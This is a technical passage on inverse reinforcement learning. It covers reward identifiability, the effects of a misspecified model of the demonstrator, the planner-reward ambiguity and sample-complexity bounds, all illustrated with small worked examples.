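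An unknown β has the same effect on the gap itself. Suppose β is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the prior on the rewards is uniform between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator goes to state 2 exactly 73% of the time. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on two values of the gap, 1 with probability 57% and 0.5 with probability 43%. These percentages come from the prior density of each combination of β and gap, and more data of the same kind doesn't change them.

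The prior has more to decide when rewards depend on actions. Suppose that the true rewards are (0, 1), but the learner gives each of the four state-action rewards an independent Gaussian prior with a mean of zero and the same variance. With unlimited data and β = 2, both the posterior mean and the MAP estimate are the shortest vector of rewards that reproduces the policy:

| Move | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
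|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Under this reward, choosing to go to state 2 is worth 0.4 more than choosing to go to state 1, but being in state 2 is worth only 0.2 more than being in state 1. The demonstrator actually cared only about being in state 2. If someone swaps the controls, so that the action for state 2 leads to state 1, an agent that plans with the inferred reward keeps choosing the same action and stays in state 1 forever. A second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 would prevent this mistake. The prior would then determine only the constant, and the posterior mean would be −0.5 for both actions in state 1 and 0.5 for both in state 2.

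## Errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator

The identifiability results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on its reward. No simple model of people is exactly right, so it matters which errors in the model cause the learner to infer the wrong reward.

Skalse and Abate define this precisely. The learner assumes a model f, which gives the policy that each reward would produce, but the demonstrator follows a different model g. With unlimited data, the learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward R_H for which

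f(R_H) = g(R*)

R_H is a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour if the assumed model f had been right. The model f is robust to the demonstrator's actual model g if every such R_H is equivalent to the true reward R*, whatever R* is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f would lead to a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct.

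### Errors that do no harm

An error in the inverse temperature β meets even the stricter criterion, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so the learner infers the true reward scaled by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one, up to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational model, this is the only error that preserves the ranking. The true β may depend on the reward, but it must be the same in every state.

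With little data, however, a wrong β can still cause errors, as it did in Choi and Kim's five-state chain. The scale of the inferred reward also matters if the learner compares it with a known reward. Suppose the learner knows that r1 is 0.4, and the true r2 is 0.9. If it assumes twice the true β, it halves the gap between r1 and r2 and infers an r2 of 0.65. In the corridor version of the example, leaving state 1 is better if r1 is less than half of r2, so the learner wrongly decides to stay.

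If only the optimal policies matter, a Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a much wider range of demonstrators. It works for any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, a demonstrator might choose the better of two actions 90% of the time, however much a mistake lowers the return. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers that every mistake lowers the return by log(9)/2, or about 1.10. The inferred reward gives the right policy but doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones.

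An entropy-regularised demonstrator falls outside this class. In the earlier choice between a dead end worth 1 and a junction with two roads worth 0.9 each, it chooses the junction 64% of the time when β is 1. A Boltzmann learner infers that the roads are worth 0.59 more than the dead end, when they are worth 0.1 less. Conversely, if the roads are worth 1.1 each, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator slightly prefers the junction, and an entropy-regularised learner infers that they are worth 0.59 less than the dead end. A learner that assumes the entropy-regularised model preserves the ranking of policies only if its error is in the weight on entropy.

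The model of an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification. In Skalse and Abate's version, the learner assumes that the observed actions are exactly the set of optimal actions, so it treats an occasional mistake as equally optimal. The slack variables in maximum margin planning avoid this problem if most of the demonstrations are good.

### A wrong discount factor or environment

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change which policies the inferred reward makes optimal. They presumed that a small error would at least leave the policies similar. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that there is no such guarantee, however small the error. On their scale of 0 to 1 for the distance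 between two rewards, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. (The theorem about discounting excludes environments where actions make no difference.)

A short calculation, which is not from their papers, shows where the damage comes from. Let γ be the demonstrator's discount factor and γ′ the one the learner assumes. Both rewards have to produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, and writing each in terms of its own optimal values and subtracting gives

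R_H(s, a) = R*(s, a) + shaping + (γ − γ′) · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V_H(s′)

where V_H is the optimal value under the inferred reward and γ′. The shaping term is harmless under the true γ, but the last term is an unwanted bonus or penalty for reaching certain states. If rewards can be any size, the learner may choose any V_H, and so even a tiny error in γ can outweigh the true reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the last term is at most |γ − γ′|/(1 − γ′). An error of 0.01 then changes the reward by at most 0.02 per step when γ′ is 0.5, but by as much as 1 when γ′ is 0.99. Wrong transition probabilities add a similar term, γ times the error they cause in the expected V_H of the next state.

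The corridor provides an example of a large error when the rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the true rewards are (0.6, 1), the corridor's reward is known to be 0, the way back from state 2 is direct, and the demonstrator has a γ of 0.5 and a β of 2. The demonstrator then stays in state 1 with probability 55% and in state 2 with probability 69%. A learner that assumes γ′ = 0.9 can match both percentages exactly with the rewards (0.51, 0.56). It infers that state 1 is almost as rewarding as state 2, when the demonstrator actually stays in state 1 so often because it discounts future rewards more heavily than the learner assumes.

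If an agent in state 1 could make a permanent move with an 80% chance of reaching state 2 and a 20% chance of getting stuck in the corridor, it should do so under the true rewards, because the move is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 0.6. Under the inferred rewards, the move is worth 0.44 and staying is worth 0.51, so an agent that maximizes them would stay.

This kind of error is likely with human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows, whereas all three standard models assume a constant discount factor γ.

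### Nearly identical policies

Even if the learner's model is right, the policy it is given may be slightly distorted, for instance because it was estimated from samples. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to small distortions exactly when very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model has this property. In the two-state example with β = 2, gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 give probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75% for going to state 2, although the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

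Skalse and Abate concede that their proof covers only rewards very close to zero, and a demonstrator that is almost indifferent to everything is unlikely. Requiring a minimum size for the reward could exclude such cases. They are more worried about errors in the assumed discounting and transitions, where for every true reward, a badly wrong one fits the behaviour equally well.

### Planners and rewards

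One response to a wrong model of the demonstrator is to infer the model from behaviour along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner has the exact policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

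Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The table lists four pairs for a demonstrator who always goes to state 2 and what each pair implies for someone who wants to help.

| Planner | Reward | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for being in state 2 | Bring the demonstrator to state 2 |
| Minimises total reward | −1 for being in state 2 | Keep the demonstrator out of state 2 |
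| Always goes to state 2, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing to do |
| Maximises immediate reward only | 1 for choosing "go to 2" | Let the demonstrator keep choosing it, wherever it leads |

Watching the demonstrator in more environments may not help, since a planner can specify behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the helper adopts, some reward makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the two-state example, starting from state 1, the worst possible loss is 2. A helper that chooses between the two states by tossing a coin can lose 1, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

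### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate π, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
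2. Some degenerate pairs need little more than a description of π. Examples are the planner that ignores the reward, and the short-sighted planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions. The intended pair therefore has a rival of similar complexity with exactly the opposite reward.
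4. The intended pair, the one that people would consider reasonable, is much more complex than the minimum.

The proofs of steps 1 to 3 hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly. A language built for the purpose could express the intended pair as a single symbol. Even in a reasonable language, pairs of "similar" complexity can differ considerably in probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. But the choice of language would determine which pair is favoured, and that choice is not evidence about what the person wants.

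Step 4 is a conjecture with qualitative support. Separating preferences from biases requires saying how large each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the intended pair contains many choices that π does not determine. This is plausible, but a short rule may still exist that nobody has found. Step 3 doesn't depend on Step 4, and the reversed pair alone makes simplicity an unreliable guide.

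The argument does not apply to a learner that fixes the planner in advance, as ordinary IRL does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments "normative assumptions" because they determine what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observation alone. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, since people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree.

### Assumptions about how people plan

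Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Bayesian approach but change the model of how the demonstrator plans. They assume that people choose between familiar routines as well as single actions. For example, someone crossing a city considers taking a taxi or walking, but may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If the person takes a taxi, a learner that ignores this could wrongly infer that they like sitting in taxis.

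In one model, the demonstrator picks a routine with probability proportional to exp(β × its value) and follows it to the end. The learner observes only individual actions, so it sums the probabilities of all sequences of routines that could have produced them.

The running example is a taxi driver on a 5×5 grid, where most moves cost 1 but up to five squares are free to enter. The driver knows the way to a workplace next to the destination and goes there first out of habit. On five simulated journeys, in which the driver planned exactly as the hierarchical method assumed, that method accurately found the free squares, while standard Bayesian IRL failed.

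Cundy and Filan also tested the method on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to reach a target Wikipedia article by following links. This is a better test because the players are human and their goal is known. Including routines made the method much better at predicting the target. Even when the learner had only a vague prior over the routines, the method still did better than standard Bayesian IRL.

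When a demonstrator takes a longer but familiar route, the learner must assume that the demonstrator chose it to simplify planning and not for the scenery, because the route is consistent with both explanations. Computation is another obstacle, since the number of possible sequences generally grows exponentially with the number of states.

Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and colleagues allow for attitudes to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan confirmed that a wrong model of human biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, but they don't show how accurate a model of real people has to be.

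A more ambitious idea is that apparent biases are optimal once the time and effort of thinking are counted, at least in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject.

### Learning the biases from known rewards

If the reward is known in some tasks, the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks is evidence about the planner. Suppose an experimenter knows that the rewards for the impatient demonstrator in the corridor are (0.6, 1). The log-odds of staying are 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. For any γ below 0.6, their ratio should be (0.6 − γ)/0.4, whatever β is. The observed ratio of one quarter gives γ = 0.5, and the log-odds then give β = 2. The learner can use these values in tasks where the reward is unknown, and so avoid mistaking impatience for contentment.

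Learning a person's planner from tasks with known rewards, then using it to infer rewards in new tasks, requires two assumptions. The first is that the planner is the same in the new tasks, although people may be patient with money and impatient with food. The second is that the reward in the first tasks is what the person really wanted. An experimenter who pays for points knows how many points each outcome earns, but a bored participant may care more about finishing early.

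Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps with more flexible models but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related approach that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. This approach favours planners close to rationality, so it excludes the reversed pair by assumption.

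Another option is to ask people what they want or have them compare outcomes. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other sources of data. But answers are behaviour too, and the learner still needs a model of how they relate to the reward. If it assumes that people usually report their preferences correctly, a reversed reward becomes very improbable. Question order affects people's answers, which suggests that this assumption is only approximately true.

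### How the fault shows in each formulation

For the earlier demonstrator that stays in whichever state it starts in, maximum margin planning returns a zero reward, but the slack of 2 on each demonstration shows that the fit is poor.

The output of a Bayesian learner with β = 2 and a uniform prior has no such term. After 100 observations from each state, the posterior puts more than 95% probability on a gap between −0.3 and 0.3, which means the demonstrator is close to indifferent, and each further observation strengthens that conclusion. Yet an indifferent demonstrator would stay 200 times in a row with a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁰. The posterior doesn't reveal this misfit, because it only compares rewards with one another. Comparing the observed behaviour with the posterior's predictions can reveal it. Inferring β as well doesn't fix the problem, because a random demonstrator (β =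 0) explains the data no better than an indifferent one.

Neither check works when a wrong reward compensates for the error in the assumed model. For example, an optimal version of the impatient demonstrator always stays in state 1 or state 2. With γ′ = 0.9, the true rewards (0.6, 1) are outside the feasible set but (0.95, 1) is inside it, so a maximum margin method can explain this behaviour without slack. The Boltzmann version has the same problem, because the rewards (0.51, 0.56) reproduce its action probabilities exactly.

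A second environment can expose this error. With the corridor removed, the learner predicts that the Boltzmann demonstrator will go to state 2 with probability 52%, but the true probability is 60%. Enough observations would rule out the inferred rewards with γ′ = 0.9, but not the combination of sign-reversed true rewards and a matching reversed planner, which also predicts 60%.

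## How many demonstrations are needed

The identifiability results assume exact knowledge of the environment and the demonstrator's policy. With finite data, the learner has to estimate both, and the amount of data it needs depends on the goal. If the goal is a policy nearly as valuable as the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of trajectories applies, and it doesn't grow with the number of states. Other bounds apply if the goal is to recover a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, or the whole feasible reward set.

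### Estimating the demonstrator's policy

If an optimal demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one visit reveals that action, so the learner needs to see each state the demonstrator visits only once. If there are n such states and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, then N independent trajectories all miss a given state with probability at most (1 − p)^N, and miss at least one of the n states with probability at most n(1 − p)^N. Lazzati and Metelli use this argument to bound the number of trajectories needed by log(n/δ)/p for a failure probability of δ. With 100 states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of trajectories, about 760 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing them all.

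Measuring how strongly a noisy demonstrator prefers one state to another takes longer. Suppose β is known in the two-state example and the true gap r2 − r1 is 1. If β is 2, the learner needs about 2,000 moves to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.05. If β is 20, it needs roughly 88,000, because it can estimate the gap only from how often the demonstrator goes to state 1, which happens about once in 22,000 moves. The learner can still tell which state the demonstrator prefers in fewer moves when β is 20 than when it is 2.

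### Finding one reward that explains the policy

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies Ng and Russell's original problem with unknown transition probabilities. The learner knows the demonstrator's action in every state but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, so the paper's sample complexity bound is on the number of observed transitions, not the number of demonstrations.

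In Ng and Russell's condition, each state and alternative action has a row F of known numbers, and the gap between the expert's action and the alternative is F·R, where R is the reward. Komanduru and Honorio require that some reward R*, with absolute values that add up to 1, make every gap at least b > 0 (they write β for b). In the two-state example, b can be as large as 1, but adding the redundant action that leads to state 2 with probability 0.99 lowers this maximum to 0.01. If no positive b exists, even a tiny estimation error can leave only useless rewards, and no finite sample is enough.

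Their method minimises the sum of the reward's absolute values while keeping every estimated gap at 1 or more. Let F̂ be the estimate of F, with an error of at most ε in each entry, and let R̂ be the solution. The proof that R̂ works in the true environment is short:

1. An error of ε in each entry changes a gap by at most ε·Σ|R(s)|. The true gaps under R̂ are therefore at least 1 − ε·Σ|R̂(s)|.
2. The estimated gaps under R* are at least b − ε. Dividing R* by b − ε raises them to at least 1, so this rescaled reward is an allowed solution, with absolute values that add up to 1/(b − ε).
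3. R̂ has the smallest sum of all allowed solutions, so its sum is at most 1/(b − ε). The true gaps are then at least 1 − ε/(b − ε), which is not negative as long as ε ≤ b/2.

The remaining work is to find how many samples m make ε that small. For n states and k actions, the answer is

m ≥ (64/(αb²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ)

where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as n²·log(nk)/b², but α can't exceed 1/n, because the probabilities of the n states add up to 1. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as n³.

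They tested the method on random MDPs with five states and five actions, and with seven of each, where b was about 0.0032. Once the sample was large enough, it found a correct reward in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's linear program did so far less often. The linear program probably did worse because it accepts estimated gaps of zero, which a small error can turn negative.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives a minimum number of samples that any method needs. The proof uses n problems with two actions each, constructed so that the reward that solves one problem fails in all the others. The transition probabilities differ so little between problems that each observed move carries at most about 2n²b² units of information about which problem the learner faces. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information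 theory, a learner needs about ½·log n units to pick the right problem more than half the time. The learner must therefore observe at least on the order of log n/(n²b²) moves, which is n·log n when b is as large as the construction allows.

Under both bounds, halving b quadruples the data required, but the bounds are far apart. For the seven-state test, the lower bound is about 370 moves and the upper bound is about 1.4 billion, even with α at its maximum of 1/7 and a 5% chance of failure. Komanduru and Honorio ran five methods on this problem, including Bayesian IRL with a Laplacian prior, and all succeeded less than half the time when the number of moves was near the lower bound. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show how close the lower bound is to the true requirement.

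### Estimating the whole feasible set

In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) study how accurately the learner can estimate the feasible set of rewards, without choosing one reward from it. Rewards may depend on actions. The learner can query a simulator for any state and action, and can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state.

The analysis builds each feasible reward, as Skalse and Abate do, from the optimal values ψ(s) and the amounts by which the inferior actions fall short. Suppose the learner has the right policy but estimated transitions T̂. Take any reward in the true feasible set, keep its ψ and its shortfalls, and replace T by T̂. The result is in the estimated set by construction, and it differs from the original by

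γ · |Σ_s′ (T(s, a, s′) − T̂(s, a, s′)) · ψ(s′)|

This difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples for that state and action.

The aim is to use the reward in a known target environment with discount factor γ′, where its optimal Q-values should be accurate to within ε. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this with a number of samples on the order of

γ²·R_max²·n·k/((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²)

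apart from logarithms. For 100 states, five actions, rewards of at most 1, discount factors of 0.9 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives about four million. The theorem assumes that every reward that explains the behaviour in the original environment also explains what the demonstrator would do in the target. The corridor violates this assumption, so more samples from the original two-state environment would not solve that problem.

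The 2021 guarantee concerns one chosen reward from each set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require accuracy for all rewards at once. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. For tasks that last H steps, with transition probabilities that may change from step to step, any method needs on the order of

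(H³·n·k/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + n)

samples, and uniform sampling needs no more than this apart from logarithms. If the transition probabilities stay the same, H² replaces H³.

The additional n in the brackets comes from learning the whole set. The learner needs to estimate the average of only one function ψ over the next states for a single reward, but covering all rewards requires the average of every possible ψ, and so the full distribution over n next states. The proof of the lower bound uses actions that make half of the next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with n, so identifying the right one requires an amount of information proportional to n.

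The two bounds have the same form but very different constants. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, unchanging transition probabilities, an error ε of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is about 870,000 samples and the upper bound about 190 billion. If the demonstrator chooses at random among its optimal actions, taking each at least 10% of the time, learning which actions it uses adds only about 23,000 samples to the upper bound. This number doesn't depend on ε, because the learner only needs to know whether the demonstrator ever takes an action, not how often.

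### Why restricting the reward can make estimation harder

These guarantees depend on letting the reward vary with the action and the time step. Metelli and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in most early methods.

A variation on the two-state example shows why. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to state 2 with probability 0.501 from either state, and the alternative does so with probability 0.499. The feasible set is still r2 ≥ r1. If the learner's estimates swap the two probabilities, its feasible set becomes r1 ≥ r2. The reward (−1, 1) is then a distance of 1 from the nearest reward in the estimated set, even though each probability is wrong by only 0.002. The learner needs about 340,000 trials of each action to get the order right with 95% probability. Komanduru and Honorio's b is 0.002 here, and their separation condition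 rules out such a sudden reversal if the sample is large enough.

If rewards can depend on the action, adding about 0.002 to the reward for the demonstrated action is enough to make it optimal again under the swapped probabilities. The estimated set of rewards then changes only slightly, but this is because so many rewards already fit the behaviour.

Requiring a minimum margin can also fail. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which a small estimation error leaves no reward that meets the requirement. They leave open how accuracy for the whole set relates to accuracy for the single reward selected by a criterion such as maximum margin.

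### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator and a known reward, the learner needs at least on the order of n·k/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to find a nearly optimal policy. The table compares this bound with the IRL bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Source | What the learner must get right | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
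| Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 | One reward that explains the policy | At most n²/(αb²(1 − γ)⁴) |
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2021 | The same | At least log n/(n²b²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Q-values in the target for a chosen reward | At most nk/((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | The whole feasible set | H³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε², at least and at most |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | A policy for a known reward | At least nk/((1 − γ)³ε²) |

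When γ′ equals γ, the 2021 bound has one more factor of 1/(1 − γ) than ordinary reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that IRL is harder, because it is only an upper bound, and Metelli and colleagues say they don't know whether it can be improved. The 2023 lower bound doesn't show whether IRL is harder either, because it applies to errors in rewards, which can add up to errors H times as large in values. The paper leaves the lower bound for values to future work.

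*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) describes the theory of IRL as much less developed than that of standard RL, with results missing even for the usual case in which the learner has a fixed set of the demonstrator's trajectories and no simulator.

Such a record contains no data on where the demonstrator's unused actions lead. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore defines two sets that the learner can estimate, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. It also proves a negative result about the rewards in the smaller set under the older definition, which requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal from every state. The paper concludes that the older feasible set is not an interesting target for learning.

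The number of states is another obstacle. With 20 on-off variables and five actions, n²k is about five trillion. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set can handle large state spaces. They study linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of each state and action.

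### Using the posterior to decide when to stop

The bounds so far cover the worst case, so they can be far higher than the number of demonstrations a particular problem requires. A Bayesian learner can instead use its posterior after each demonstration to check whether it has enough data. It can do this with Brown and Niekum's bound on policy loss, which is a high percentile of the losses under rewards sampled from the posterior.

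A modest number of sampled rewards can be enough. With 59 independent samples, the largest loss is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the posterior loss with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 losses fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This holds for any number of states. Samples from a random walk are correlated, so the learner needs more of them.

The table shows how the posterior changes with the number of observations in the two-state example, with β = 2, a uniform prior, and a demonstrator that starts in state 1 and always goes to state 2.

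| Observations per state | Probability that state 2 is better | 95% bound on policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 96% | 0 |

A learner that tolerates a loss of 0.25 could stop after four moves. For an error of 0.2, a 5% chance of failure and one feature per state, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 1,750 trajectories. But their guarantee requires no assumption about how often the demonstrator errs, whereas the reliability of the posterior bound depends on the accuracy of the prior and the likelihood.

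If the learner assumes β = 20 when the true value is 2, the posterior probability that state 1 is better is only about 2% after one move from each state, compared with 23% under the correct β. The 95% bound on policy loss is already zero, so the learner stops. Sampling more rewards would not help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of a percentile of the wrong posterior.

### Choosing what to observe

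A learner can reduce the data it needs by choosing which states and actions to sample. Metelli and colleagues developed an algorithm called TRAVEL, which uses the simulator to sample the states and actions that matter most for performance in the target environment. It takes fewer samples of actions that are clearly inferior there. On a chain with six states and ten actions, TRAVEL reached nearly optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better at the start.

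They also combined TRAVEL with four rules for picking a reward from the estimated feasible set and tested them on 200 random MDPs. Picking a reward at random led to slower progress than the other three rules: maximising the smallest lead, Abbeel and Ng's approach, and maximum entropy IRL. The maximum margin criterion can therefore help a learner find a good policy from limited data.

TRAVEL mainly reduces uncertainty about the environment, while Bayesian methods usually treat the environment as known and use questions to reduce uncertainty about the demonstrator. Metelli and colleagues report that Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed a method of this kind in 2009 but gave no bound on the number of questions.

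*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the expected number of demonstrations a noisy demonstrator must give for the learned policy to be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning close to optimal with high probability. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrations. Its method, PAC-EIG, chooses which demonstrations to request by their expected information gain, the average amount by which they would reduce the learner's uncertainty about whether its policy is good enough. It therefore doesn't use demonstrations to learn details of the reward that wouldn't affect the policy. The paper also shows that an earlier heuristic for requesting whole trajectories can prevent learning completely.

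A bound of this kind is possible because the learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether its policy is good enough. If each demonstration removes at least a fixed amount of that uncertainty on average, the expected number of demonstrations is at most the initial uncertainty divided by that amount. The argument fails when no available demonstration is informative, as when a learner that will act in the corridor can watch the demonstrator only in the original environment.

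### How fast the posterior converges

There seems to be no published general convergence rate for the posterior in Bayesian IRL. The available theorems establish consistency, meaning that the posterior eventually concentrates on the right answer, but not how quickly this happens. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its posterior concentrates around the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, and states that this is not a result about the rate.

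*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves consistency for the related problem of inferring an objective from decisions made in varying circumstances. The main condition is that every wrong objective would lead to a different decision from the true one in some circumstances that actually occur. The two-state example fails this condition, since (−1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same behaviour.

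In this example, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and the true gap is strictly between −2 and 2, the width of the posterior for the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. If the demonstrator is optimal and always goes to state 2, but the learner assumes β = 2, the posterior mean of the gap approaches 2, and its distance from 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This convergence is faster, but the limit is wrong unless the true gap is 2.
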